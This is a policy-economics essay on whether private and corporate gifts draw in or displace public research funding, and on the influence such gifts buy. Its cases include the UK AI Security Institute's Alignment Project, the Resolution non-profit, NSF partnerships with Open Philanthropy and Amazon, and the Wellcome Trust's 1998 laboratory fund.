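The Alignment Project was partly a bet that researchers from other subjects could make progress quickly. Geoffrey Irving, who was the Institute's chief scientist, defended this bet in an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. He said the world had not yet treated alignment as a problem worthy of the best researchers from various fields, so some important results might still be easy to find. He thought outsiders might need only a good definition and fairly simple mathematics. Progress on one such problem, a mathematical model of how AI systems combine fast computation with rules of thumb, might take six months or a year.

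Irving was recruiting mathematicians at the time, so he had a reason to be encouraging. His new colleague Daniel Murfet did make such a move, giving up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. But Murfet changed careers, whereas a professor with a one-year grant can return to their old subject after a year.

Learning a new field also takes time. If a mathematician spends the first half of a one-year grant catching up, the grant buys only six months of alignment research. If they then stay in the field for three more years, the total rises to three and a half years. The value of recruiting newcomers therefore depends heavily on what they do after the grant, and the Alignment Project's first grants haven't ended yet.

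The Institute's alignment team tried to make the move easier by offering grantees an expert to discuss ideas with throughout their work. This help may matter almost as much as the money to an economist who has never worked on AI. It also means the programme's results depend on a few civil servants with alignment experience.

### The team that left to start Resolution

Several of those civil servants left in 2026 to start Resolution, a non-profit originally called Sequent, with its main office in Berkeley, California. Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts were three of its seven founders. The other four, including Murfet, came from Timaeus, an alignment non-profit. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Other researchers from the Institute's alignment team also joined Resolution.

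In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving the AI Security Institute (AISI) for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, but would continue to advise the Institute. He called the job his favourite so far and invited experienced research directors to replace him.

Resolution aims to find stronger reasons to trust advanced AI than experiments on current systems can provide. It combines mathematical theory with experiments and wants AI systems to do much of the work. The founders initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

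Coefficient Giving then gave Resolution $160 million (about £120 million), more than four times the Alignment Project's total. Of this, $108 million is the basic grant, and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution says the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. One large grant made sense for a foundation that was short of staff rather than money.

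Money was easier to find than experienced researchers. In its launch announcement, Resolution named the shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new organisations as one of the bottlenecks to spending the field's money. It acknowledged that it might worsen this shortage by recruiting the same people. It has no current plans to hire researchers who need a lot of mentoring, which it admitted might reduce opportunities for people early in their careers.

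Resolution pays well above the norm for universities and non-profits, though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer. Goolsbee's argument is most relevant to alignment here. If Resolution doubles the salary of someone who already does alignment research at a university, half of the new salary buys no extra research unless the person becomes more productive. The other half pays for work that the university had been funding, so it adds research only if the university hires another alignment researcher. But if the higher salary attracts a physicist to alignment, or keeps an alignment researcher from taking a job on a company's products, all of that person's work is additional.

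Computing could make the shortage of researchers less important. Alignment groups buy too little computing to affect its price, and Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that write code, run experiments and help with proofs. If these systems can replace scarce researchers, more of the money will produce research. Resolution's founders aren't confident that this will work in time, because AI systems make mistakes that are hard to catch and are worse than the best researchers at choosing problems. Irving told 80,000 Hours that spending more on computing in any one area usually brings strongly diminishing returns.

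### What the move added and what it cost

Resolution's founders already worked on alignment, so moving them to a new organisation didn't increase the number of people in the field. Any increase depends on whom Resolution hires next and whether their old employers replace them. For example, if Resolution reaches 60 staff, with 30 from other alignment jobs and 30 from outside the field, the field gains 30 people if nobody fills the vacated jobs and 60 if outsiders fill them all.

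The researchers may also achieve more by working together. Resolution's founders expect ideas from different branches of alignment theory to fill each other's gaps, and think this will happen faster in one organisation than among groups that talk every six months. This is plausible, but Resolution is too new to have tested it.

The Institute lost its chief scientist and the person who ran the Alignment Project's operations. Irving also spent much of his time advising teams across the Institute and talking to officials about policy. His part-time advice will replace only some of that work. But the Institute has more than 100 technical staff and may find good successors.

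In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* said that applications for a second round of the Alignment Project should open in the summer. By August, the Institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The departures are an obvious possible cause, but a tighter budget, a change in priorities or the work of managing the first 60 grants could also explain the decision.

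If the departures were the cause, private money may have reduced public funding in a way that the studies of government budgets don't cover. A public programme would have stopped because its staff had left for a privately funded organisation, rather than because the Treasury had cut funding in response to a donor's gift. But Coefficient Giving's grant can't fully explain the departures, since Irving decided to leave for family reasons and the founders launched Resolution before they announced the grant. His colleagues' reasons are not public, and the hope of private funding may have made it easier for them to follow him.

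Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is larger than the likely loss of funding from the second round. The Institute hadn't announced a budget for that round, but if it had matched the first, outside researchers would have lost £27 million, less than a quarter of the grant. But the Alignment Project funded academics in many subjects, some of them new to alignment, while Resolution mainly wants experienced researchers for its own teams. Resolution has set aside a small part of its grant for outside research, which could replace some of the lost funding.

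The move therefore probably increased alignment research overall, though by much less than $160 million worth, at least until Resolution has hired many people from outside the field. It was probably bad for the joint fund. Much of the case for giving to the Alignment Project was that the Institute could find and assess small academic projects that private foundations had no time for, and some of the people who did this are now at Resolution. Before contributing to the Institute's next academic programme, a donor should find out who will choose the projects and advise the researchers.

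## How much influence a minority contribution buys

Suppose a foundation's gift leads a science agency to spend £10 million on alignment instead of robotics. The gift's supporters call this crowding in, because public spending on alignment has risen. Critics call it influence, because a private body has changed what taxpayers pay for, at the expense of robotics.

A donor who claims to have drawn public money into alignment is also claiming agenda influence, which means that a private contributor changed what public research money is spent on. If officials would have spent the money on alignment anyway, the donor deserves neither credit nor criticism for that spending. A donor can also have agenda influence without drawing in public money, by changing which alignment projects the government chooses.

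### What it costs to move a public dollar

The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is a good case for estimating the price of influence, because the private contribution is known. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million. Assume that this was part of the programme's $20 million, so the NSF paid $15 million, and let x be the share of that $15 million that the NSF would have spent on AI safety without the gift. The gift then moved 15 × (1 − x) million public dollars into safety, and each of them cost the donor

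**5 / (15 × (1 − x))** dollars.

| x | Public money moved into safety | Private cost per public dollar moved | Private cost per extra dollar of safety research, public and private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15m | $0.33 | $0.25 |
| 0.5 | $7.5m | $0.67 | $0.40 |
| 0.8 | $3m | $1.67 | $0.63 |
| 1 | nil | – | $1.00 |

The last column counts the donor's own $5 million as extra research, which is right only if the donor would not otherwise have spent it on safety. Open Philanthropy was already funding AI safety research and might well have spent the $5 million on it anyway. In that case the gift added only the public money it moved, and the third column gives the true cost. Joining the NSF was then better than funding researchers directly only if it moved more than $5 million, which requires x to be below two-thirds.

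If the $5 million was in addition to $20 million of public money, influence was cheaper, at 25 cents per public dollar when x is 0 and $1.25 when x is 0.8.

The price is higher for a donor who cares only about alignment, since some of the programme's awards went to subjects such as self-driving cars. If half of the NSF's $15 million went to alignment research, and a tenth of the $15 million would have gone there without the gift, then the gift moved $6 million into alignment, at a cost of 83 cents per dollar moved.

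Nobody has published an estimate of x, and NSF officials may not know it. The call for proposals suggests that x was well above zero. Three divisions of the NSF's computing directorate ran the programme and invited applicants to use methods such as program analysis, simulation, testing and formal verification. These are established subjects in computer science, and many of the applicants could probably have sought money for similar work from other NSF programmes.

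On the other hand, the NSF excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance, as well as ordinary applications of machine learning that did not address safety. Researchers could most easily have relabelled this kind of work to fit the call, so excluding it probably lowered x.

A reasonable guess is that x was between 0.3 and 0.8, which gives a price between 48 cents and $1.67 per public dollar. This range includes both good and bad deals for a donor who would have funded safety research anyway.

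### Where a contributor can steer

A small gift can have the most influence when it decides whether a programme exists. The NSF presented Safe Learning-Enabled Systems as a partnership from the start, putting the logos of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures on the call and writing that the programme "builds on the joint goals" of the three organisations. The donors may have proposed the programme, or the NSF may have planned it and then looked for partners. OpenAI can't have had this kind of influence over the Alignment Project, which had been running for six months when the company joined. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences might have had it, since they were there at the launch.

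The wording of a call for proposals affects everyone who applies, including those who don't get funded. In its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the NSF listed failures it wanted researchers to prevent, including crashes, prediction errors and systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment. It also asked for ways to reverse-engineer the internal logic of trained models. Every applicant had to define safety precisely and plan how to test for it, or the NSF would return the proposal unread.

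A donor worried about advanced AI would want this wording, but that doesn't show a donor wrote it, because NSF officials who specialise in verifying software could have chosen much the same words. Even if the donors helped with the wording, they did not get a programme confined to alignment.

In the British case, though, OpenAI probably borrowed the fund's language. UK AISI asks for research on "mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems", and OpenAI described the purpose of its grant in almost the same words. The Institute had opened its competition long before.

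Advisers and reviewers can steer a programme without paying for it. The UK AI Security Institute lists seven expert advisers who "will guide the direction and research focus" of the Alignment Project. One is Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit LawZero was among the first grantees. The Institute does not say that advisers choose projects, so this doesn't mean he had any part in the decision, but it shows that advisers as well as backers can have a stake in a fund's choices. The Institute's own staff probably had more influence than the backers or the advisers. They helped shortlisted teams sharpen their "theory of change", or account of how the research would lead to safer AI.

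Unlike the NSF's donors, backers of the Alignment Project could score proposals. Final decisions would be based on the panel's and the funders' assessments, according to a summary of the call by fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. The summary does not include the weight given to each.

Backers can also influence which projects get funded by choosing among those that reviewers have already approved. For example, a company could offer to fund 12 of the 41 teams that reached the Alignment Project's shortlist but missed the final 60. If it picked the 12 most useful to it, the fund's portfolio would change without any reviewer changing a score. CIFAR openly chose among projects when it restricted its money to Canadian ones. The UK AI Security Institute says the coalition of funders may consider grants above £1 million in future, which would let backers enlarge the projects they like best.

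OpenAI's claim that it did not influence the selection is believable for the reviews, but it doesn't establish who decided which projects the money would fund. OpenAI did influence the selection if it picked projects from the Institute's ranked list, but not if the Institute moved down the list in order.

OpenAI may not have wanted to change anything about the Alignment Project. When it announced the gift, it argued that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers should explore theory and unconventional ideas. The Alignment Project was already funding research in complexity theory, economics and cryptography. A donor whose priorities match the fund's has no need to interfere, and its gift still leads to more research with those priorities.

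Seeing proposals is also useful to a donor. Open Philanthropy could later fund a good application that the NSF had turned down, and a company could benefit commercially from seeing unpublished ideas early. The presence of Open Philanthropy's staff might also have made reviewers who hoped for a grant from it hesitate to criticise its favourite topics. There is no evidence that this happened, but it could happen without anyone intending it.

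Finally, a contributor can threaten not to fund the next round or the next programme. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, so officials planning another round would have good reason to avoid upsetting it, even if it never made a demand. NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding* (2014) quotes Hegde, an economist who studied political pressure on medical research, as saying that the NIH has to pay attention to Congress because it depends on Congress for its funding. A partner that provides a fifth or a quarter of one programme's money has much less power than Congress.

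### Lobbying for rare diseases

Hegde's research is the best evidence on how far private groups can redirect a public science budget. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (Hegde and Sampat, 2015) examines 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. Patient groups such as the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation lobbied Congress for more research on their diseases. Members of Congress often responded with "soft earmarks", passages in the reports accompanying spending bills that urge the NIH to support research on a particular disease.

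Hegde and Sampat tracked changes in lobbying, earmarks and grants for each disease over time, and found that more lobbying was followed by more earmarks. They then looked separately at two kinds of NIH grant:

- For grants that the NIH awarded through calls for research on chosen topics, one more earmark was associated with about 18% more money for the disease the following year.
- For grants to researchers who had proposed their own topics, the increase was about 5%, which could easily have been due to chance.

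These percentages are converted from the estimates in Hegde and Sampat's appendix. Lobbying had no detectable link of its own with grants once earmarks were taken into account. The groups apparently succeeded by persuading Congress, which then influenced the topics on which the NIH invited proposals.

The targeted calls made up less than a third of the NIH's grants, so the overall effect was modest. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts it at 3% to 15% of the agency's new spending on rare diseases. Some of the association may not be causal, because a scientific breakthrough could lead patients to lobby, Congress to take an interest and the NIH to issue a call in the same few years. Hegde and Sampat controlled for the number of publications on each disease, which only partly accounts for such breakthroughs.

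If donors had moved only 3% to 15% of the NSF's $15 million, each public dollar they moved would have cost them between $2.22 and $11. This is probably too pessimistic, because Open Philanthropy was a partner in a specific call, while the patient groups tried to influence an agency from outside. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was also a targeted call, the type of funding in which Hegde and Sampat found outside influence. A donor would probably have more success changing what a science agency funds through a special programme than through its ordinary grants.

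Pressure groups can also change how officials compare fields. *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, which covers 53 diseases over 19 years, reports that advocates changed the distribution of research money and promoted new measures for comparing diseases. The Los Angeles Times (2012) gives an example from 1984, when the breast cancer campaigner Rose Kushner pointed out that the NIH was spending about $11,000 per HIV/AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient. As more groups made this kind of argument, funding became more closely linked to the number of people each disease killed.

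That influence extended to diseases whose advocates had done no lobbying. The NSF's rules on how applicants must define and test safety could have a similar effect on computer science if researchers keep using them in other proposals.

### Amazon and research on fairness

The NSF had already started an AI research programme with Amazon in 2019. It funded work on fairness, including problems such as software that makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others. VentureBeat reported a commitment of up to $10 million over three years, and The Intercept (2019) described a $20 million programme. If the $10 million was Amazon's part alone, the company may have paid up to half.

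The NSF published detailed rules in the 2021 call, the National Science Foundation's *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. They differ from the rules for the safety programme in an interesting way:

| | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures (safety) | Amazon (fairness) |
|---|---|---|
| Could observe the reviews | Yes | No |
| Could read proposals | Yes | No, only summary figures |
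| Who paid researchers | The NSF, using public and donated money | The NSF and Amazon, under separate agreements |
| Reports from researchers | Copies of those sent to the NSF | Could require its own reports, calls and site visits |
| Rights to the results | None in the call | Free licence to use inventions and written work |

The NSF kept Amazon out of the selection but gave it more contact with researchers afterwards. Amazon had its own agreement with each team and could manage it "at its own discretion", so a researcher who wanted the money to continue had a reason to keep the company happy. Researchers on the safety programme had no such agreement with Open Philanthropy.

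The NSF did limit this influence. Amazon's staff could advise a project only with the researchers' consent and could not direct it. Researchers had to publish their results promptly and were told not to share anything with Amazon that they did not intend to make public.

They also had to release their software under permissive licences, which let a company build the code into its own products without publishing the rest of those products' code. The NSF and Amazon generally prohibited licences that require companies to publish it. Other companies and the public could use the software on the same terms, but the rule was convenient for Amazon.

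Critics objected as soon as the partners announced the programme. Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington told VentureBeat that Amazon was able to "piggyback" on the NSF's respected peer review, and said it should just give the NSF the money. Open Philanthropy later funded the safety programme that way. Amazon was a controversial partner because it sold face recognition software that, according to outside tests, made more mistakes about people with darker skin, though Amazon disputed those findings.

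In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, Benkler (2019) made the broader objection that companies must not keep the power "to frame research on how their systems impact society". He wanted the public to pay for this research and governments to make companies share data with independent researchers.

The NSF replied to Benkler that Amazon had no role in choosing proposals, that the results would be open and that partnerships bring real-world problems to university researchers. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) printed the statement in full. The reply answers Weber's worry about the reviews better than it answers Benkler's objection. A company can benefit from a call for proposals that focuses on the questions it prefers, even if officials choose every project.

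The 2021 call gives Benkler some support. The NSF wrote that the projects "will enable broadened acceptance of AI systems", which treats fairness partly as a way to get people to accept the technology. It also required a computer scientist to lead every project. A sociologist who suspected that the police should not use face recognition at all, however fair the software, would have had trouble fitting into such a project. But the NSF also invited work that could embarrass a company, such as ways to detect bias in systems already in use and proofs that some standards of fairness are incompatible. The emphasis on computing may have been the NSF's own choice, since its computing directorate helped to run the programme.

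Amazon may also have bought less influence than its critics feared. In the fairness call, the NSF cited a 2017 scientific forum, a 2018 workshop and the US government's 2019 research strategy, which all identified fairness or the ethics of AI as a priority. The NSF would therefore probably have funded some fairness research without Amazon, so x is probably high. The introduction to the safety call cites nothing similar. This is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy affected the NSF's priorities more than Amazon did.

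### Arguments about legitimacy

Critics of private influence say donors are setting public priorities without being accountable to the public. Voters can't remove a foundation the way they can remove a minister who wastes research money. Donors' wealth makes this more worrying. *Billionaires with big ideas are privatizing American science* reports that about 40 of the richest science donors had more than $250 billion between them.

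One reply is that officials can refuse the money and remain accountable for any public funds they add. This reply is stronger for a gift that officials considered openly than for one they felt unable to refuse, and it is weaker when x is low. If a $5 million gift moved $15 million of public money away from other fields, researchers in those fields lost that money without a chance to object. Foreign public money is less of a problem, because the Canadian government answers to Canadian voters for what it pays CIFAR to do.

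A second complaint is that AI companies are paying for research on the risks of their own products. Benkler feared that industry money would corrupt such research. Even honest researchers may avoid questions that would upset a sponsor they hope will fund them again. For example, the Alignment Project funds research on ways to make advanced AI safe, but not research on whether companies should build it.

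But the Institute wrote that agenda before OpenAI joined, and "how do we make this safe?" is a natural question for a technical institute to ask. Companies that create a risk should arguably pay for research on it. A compulsory levy, spent by officials, would make them pay without giving any company a reason to expect favours. Until a government introduces one, refusing OpenAI's £5.6 million would probably mean funding fewer independent researchers. A better safeguard is to keep OpenAI out of choosing projects and out of the researchers' contracts, as the NSF did with Open Philanthropy after the award.

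Defenders of philanthropy say donors draw attention to neglected subjects. *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of a 2011 meeting on neuroscience and nanoscience organised by three private institutions, including the Kavli Foundation. The meeting led to the BRAIN Initiative, a large research programme that the US government and private donors fund jointly. The article also describes an $8 million grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation that started one of the most productive surveys in astronomy.

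Supporters of philanthropy chose these impressive cases because they went well. To judge donors' influence fairly, we would also need to know about programmes that governments joined at a donor's suggestion and later regretted. The BRAIN Initiative also suggests that a good argument at the right meeting can win public funding. If Open Philanthropy could have persuaded the NSF in the same way, the $5 million bought less influence than the table implies.

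Another common defence is that independent experts choose the projects through peer review, so a donor can't use public money to support bad research. This is an advantage over grants that a foundation makes alone. But reviewers rank the proposals that arrive in response to a call, and nobody asks them whether the agency should have issued a call on robotics instead. Hegde and Sampat offer a better reason for optimism. They found that lobbying was more closely linked to changes in funding when a disease offered good scientific opportunities, which suggests that private groups may sometimes give officials useful information. They concluded that the influence was not necessarily harmful.

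Finally, defenders say that disclosure lets the public judge for itself. Researchers on the safety programme have to name the donors in their publications, but other disclosures are less complete. The National Science Foundation's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* warns that the budgets in the agency's list of fairness awards leave out Amazon's share. An article in Issues in Science and Technology that is sympathetic to philanthropy also calls for more detailed public data on who pays for research.

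Better data would show how much each partner paid, but not what the public money would otherwise have supported. A reader of a paper from the safety programme can learn that Open Philanthropy helped pay for the research, but can't find out which other project, if any, the NSF gave up to fund it.

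## Whether public money follows a donor's offer, and whether it lasts

At the top of the range guessed above for the NSF's safety programme, a donor pays $1.67 to move one public dollar. That is a poor bargain if the public money stops when the gift does. If the NSF repeated the same spending in two more rounds without the donor, the price would fall to 56 cents per public dollar. Early private money can therefore be worth a lot if it starts a public commitment that continues after the gift ends. This seems to have happened with a fund for British university laboratories that began in 1998, but there is much less sign of it so far in the two alignment programmes.

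### The Wellcome Trust's offer

In July 1998, the British government and the Wellcome Trust set up the Joint Infrastructure Fund to build and refurbish university laboratories. Each promised £300 million. The trust, a London charity, was then the world's largest private funder of medical research. It also offered £100 million towards a synchrotron, a machine whose intense X-rays reveal the structure of molecules.

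The Wellcome Trust had previously refused to pay for university buildings. A year earlier, it had argued that their upkeep was the government's job, not a research charity's (Goddard, 1998, *Wellcome backing for basics*). It changed its mind after ministers promised new money for science. Michael Dexter, the trust's director, called that promise "essential".

The trust's offer is more convincing than the illusory matches GiveWell described, because the trust had already told the government publicly that it would not pay.

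The trust could also check whether the government's money was new. Hansard's *HC Deb 13 July 1998 vol 316 c47W* (1998), part of the official record of Parliament, gives the figures for the science budget before and after the deal:

| £ million | 1999–2000 | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous baseline | 1,349 | 1,349 | 1,349 | – |
| Government's share of the infrastructure fund | 75 | 100 | 125 | 300 |
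| Other new science programmes | 61 | 150 | 196 | 407 |

When ministers divided up the science budget that autumn, they gave the fund its own line with the same three amounts, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 27 October 1998 vol 318 cc136-7W* (1998).

### Whether the offer moved the budget

Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible for science, told Parliament that the partnership had "made possible" a £1.1 billion package. This is partly true by definition, because £400 million of it was the trust's own money. The flat baseline doesn't prove her claim either, because it was the starting point for a review of government spending and might well have been raised in that review without the trust.

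Ministers had other reasons to spend more. A national inquiry had drawn attention to outdated university equipment in 1997. A committee of MPs had called for a "substantial and sustained increase" in funding for university research and its infrastructure, as Hansard's *HC Deb 14 July 1998 vol 316 cc264-91* (1998) records. John Mulvey, director of the lobby group Save British Science, praised the trust's initiative in Times Higher Education's *Happy landing at Britain's science base* (1998), but described the £300 million as the eventual correction of a 1995 cut. He also recalled that Tony Blair had promised in 1996, before becoming prime minister, to revive British science.

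The £407 million for other programmes is also a reason for doubt. It was larger than the £300 million that the trust matched, and the government provided it without a match. A government willing to do that would probably have provided some money for laboratories too. If it would have provided £150 million, each pound from the trust drew in 50p of public money, which makes g −0.5. If it would have provided the whole £300 million, g was zero.

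It is also unclear whether the trust or the government acted first. Goddard writes that the trust changed its mind after the government's promise, which would mean private money followed public money. But Goddard also writes that the trust decided to approach the government, and Laser Focus World's *New awards benefit British universities* describes the trust working with the Treasury and the trade department to find a solution. Most likely, the trust and the government negotiated until each promise depended on the other.

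Beckett insisted that the government's money was new and that she had not taken it from universities or her department's other projects, according to Process Engineering's *Charity helps with a welcome boost for research*. Mulvey pointed out that nobody yet knew how the review would affect other departments' research budgets, where a cut could have offset some of the gain.

Dexter said the trust's other grants would not suffer. A chart in Nature's *A question of trust* (2000) shows the trust's annual grants rising from £230 million in 1998 to £392 million in 1999, which fits his claim, although the chart does not separate the new fund from the rest. The trust was getting richer and would have spent more anyway, probably on medical research. So d was low for university buildings, but it may have been high for British medical research as a whole.

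The offer probably increased public spending on laboratories, or at least brought it forward. It is much less likely to have also caused the £407 million.

The trust also gained some influence over public spending. Keith Snell of the Institute of Cancer Research wrote to a newspaper that it was a "singular coup" for a charity to obtain a £300 million public subsidy for its own priorities. He quoted the unnamed head of a public research council as asking "who's gearing who?" Dexter told Times Higher Education that the trust had no hidden agenda, though its remit limited its own support to work that would benefit biomedicine.

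The synchrotron caused more trouble. In 1998, Goddard reported that it would go to Daresbury, near Manchester. The partners later chose the trust's preferred site near Oxford, and ministers tried to blame the trust for the unpopular decision. According to Nature, the trust rejected that account.

### The fund's successor

The Joint Infrastructure Fund had grown to £750 million by 2000, but the trust's share was still £300 million. The extra £150 million probably came from the Higher Education Funding Council for England, a public body that *UK University Science Programs Promised Extra £320 Million* names as the third partner.

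Laser Focus World had described the fund as a "one-off" programme. But in July 2000 the government announced a successor, the Science Research Investment Fund, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor Announces £1 billion Science Partnership with Wellcome Trust* (2000). Its public share was much larger:

| Fund | Wellcome Trust | Government | Public money per Wellcome pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Infrastructure Fund, as announced | £300m | £300m | £1.00 |
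| Joint Infrastructure Fund, at £750m | £300m | £450m | £1.50 |
| Science Research Investment Fund, 2002–04 | £225m | £775m | £3.44 |

Public spending rose from £450 million over three years to £775 million over two. The funds are not quite comparable, because the second also paid for government research institutes and national facilities.

The trust then largely withdrew from government schemes. *And cash keeps on coming* (Davis, 2002) reports that the trust had spent more than £500 million on infrastructure with the government over two spending reviews, but would put only £25 million of its new five-year package into government schemes. It kept the other £255 million for its own programmes, which gave researchers more freedom over how they spent the money.

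Public money lasted at least four years after the trust's last large contribution. The government's 2002 spending plans included a fund for research buildings and equipment, according to The Scientist's *Research councils welcome funding boost*. The Science Research Investment Fund ran a second round and was still paying universities in the period covered by PACEC's *Evaluation of Research Capital Funding (SRIF2006-08) to Higher Education Institutions 2006-2008* (2012). In health aid, by contrast, governments may not restore their spending when donors leave.

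The Treasury continued the funding because a review had found that universities still needed more capital investment, despite the first fund's good effects, and that universities had called this one of their most pressing concerns. The trust's offer may have helped by showing that universities could spend the money well. But universities needed better laboratories before the offer, and spending on science was rising quickly for other reasons. The 2002 review alone increased it by 10% a year for three years. A similar fund might have appeared by 2002 without the trust, in which case the offer brought British universities the money three or four years earlier but did not create a permanent programme.

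### The Alignment Project after its first round

The UK AI Security Institute planned to open a second round of the Alignment Project in the summer of 2026, but no new call for alignment proposals seems to have opened by late October, and the Institute has given no reason. Its Challenge Fund is not a replacement, because it opened in March 2025, before the Alignment Project. The fund also has only £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The Institute was still advertising a post in its alignment team in October, so it has not abandoned the subject.

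The Institute's budget may explain the missing round. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), planned to give it £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four, "to maintain current operations". These figures do not allow for inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the last £60 million will buy what about £56.5 million buys in the first of those four years.

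The first round awarded over £27 million, or 45% of a £60 million annual budget. The Institute could hardly have repeated the round without its partners, who had promised money for only one. It is not publicly known whether any of them offered to pay again.

OpenAI's £5.6 million gift nearly matches the drop from £66 million to £60 million, but it cannot have crowded out that public money unless officials expected it eight months in advance. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government allocated the Institute £240 million, the total for the four years, in its June 2025 review. The Alignment Project launched the following month, and OpenAI joined in February 2026. Founding partners, however, might have discussed their plans with officials before June.

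In October 2026, the government announced an additional £120 million for the Institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), equal to half of its original four-year budget. If the Institute spent this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

The government increased the Institute's budget in October, after companies had paid into the Institute's fund in February, but there is a simpler explanation than crowding in. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to growing concern about cyber attacks, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in security incidents during testing. The trade association techUK had also asked for more money for the Institute, as it noted in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

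The Treasury described the £120 million as money for research, technical standards and testing AI systems. Some of it could pay for alignment grants, but the description did not specify an amount for them. The Institute's budget could therefore grow without more money going to outside researchers.

The British government is still interested in joint funding. The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and help develop treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million between them, mostly in credits for using their models and computers, and the government intends to raise philanthropic money too, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. Ministers published the public share separately, which they did not do for the Alignment Project.

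### After the American call closed

The National Science Foundation (NSF) has archived its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF planned awards only for the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, so the programme may have ended on schedule. NSF does not name a successor on the programme's page.

It is unclear whether the NSF kept funding safety research from its own budget. A computer scientist can seek money for such research from one of the agency's ordinary programmes, and the award would not have "SLES" in its title. If those programmes now support more safety research than they did before 2023, Open Philanthropy's gift may have had a lasting effect without creating a lasting programme. Otherwise, the gift drew extra attention to the subject for two years at most.

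### Size, conditions and timing

| | Joint Infrastructure Fund | Alignment Project | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside money with a known amount | £300m | about £6.15m in cash, and up to £5m in credits | $5m |
| Known condition on public spending | The government had to add new money | None | None |
| Timing | During a review that set three years of budgets | Just after a review that set four years of budgets | At the start of a two-year call |
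| What followed | A larger, mostly public fund that lasted until at least 2008 | A second round unlikely in 2026, but a larger general budget for the Institute | No named successor |

The effect of a gift's size is less simple than the first row suggests. The Wellcome Trust's £300 million over three years was about 7% of the annual science budget. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about 8% of the Institute's 2025/26 budget, so it mattered just as much to the officials who received it. But a gift of £300 million could lead the Treasury to negotiate, whereas the Chancellor does not need to negotiate over £5.6 million.

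Timing may have mattered as much. The trust made its offer while ministers were setting the science budget for the next three years, so they could include the government's share. The Alignment Project's partners were made public just after ministers had fixed the Institute's budget until 2030. A government can reopen such a plan, as this one did when it added £120 million, but that increase followed a series of alarming incidents, which are outside a donor's control.

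The trust's money also gave a group of British institutions a reason to ask for more. In one set of awards, the Joint Infrastructure Fund gave £320 million to projects at 27 universities, and the Treasury cited universities' wishes when it announced the fund's successor. The Alignment Project's first grants, by contrast, went to teams in eight countries, according to the UK government. Choosing the best teams from any country is sensible for research, but researchers abroad have little influence over British ministers.

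These explanations are guesses, because the three cases differ in size, conditions and timing. The cases are also a poor sample. People remember the Joint Infrastructure Fund because it was large and led to something, while an offer that ministers declined leaves little record. If only one offer in ten led to lasting public money, supporters of joint funding would still cite that one. The Wellcome case shows that public spending can outlast a donor's, but not how often it does.

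The alignment programmes are also younger. The government announced the successor to the Joint Infrastructure Fund almost two years after the original deal, and the Alignment Project will not be that old until the summer of 2027.

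## How a joint fund could show what its outside money added

Much of the uncertainty about the Alignment Project comes from not knowing how much the AI Security Institute would have spent by itself, which projects it would have chosen, and what the rejected teams did next. Officials could have recorded the first two at the time. Learning the third takes a few years and a small survey. A future fund could collect all three cheaply, though it would make too few grants for the data to answer every question.

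### What to record, and when

The most useful record is a pair of award lists. Before a new partner joins, officials rank by merit the projects they would fund with the money they already have, and record the size of each grant. When the partner's money arrives, they draw up the list again. Comparing the two lists shows which projects the new money added and which grants it only made bigger. With these lists, OpenAI could have said how many more projects its gift would support, when it said only that there would be more.

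Officials could easily have recorded which proposals would go unfunded without the partners that joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, because the Institute had probably ranked the proposals by then. The founding partners joined before anyone had applied, so officials would have to wait for the ranking and then mark where the Institute's own money ran out.

A ranked list can't show whether the government cut its own budget because it expected a gift. To show that, the department has to record its planned spending before it starts talking to donors. If it planned to spend £15 million, received £12 million from donors and then spent £13 million of its own, it withdrew £2 million, so g is 2/12, or about 0.17.

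| When | What to record | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before talks with donors | Planned public spending on the fund and on other alignment research, for at least three years | The fall in public money (g) |
| Before talks with donors | Each donor's recent spending on alignment and its plans for the money | What the donor would have given anyway (d) |
| Before new money arrives | The ranked projects, their grants and the line where existing money runs out | The projects that the new money added |
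| When grants are made | Each funder's amount for each project, split into cash, credits and investment | Who paid for what |
| One to three years later | Actual public spending, and what funded and rejected teams did | g again, and the share of money that became research (c) |

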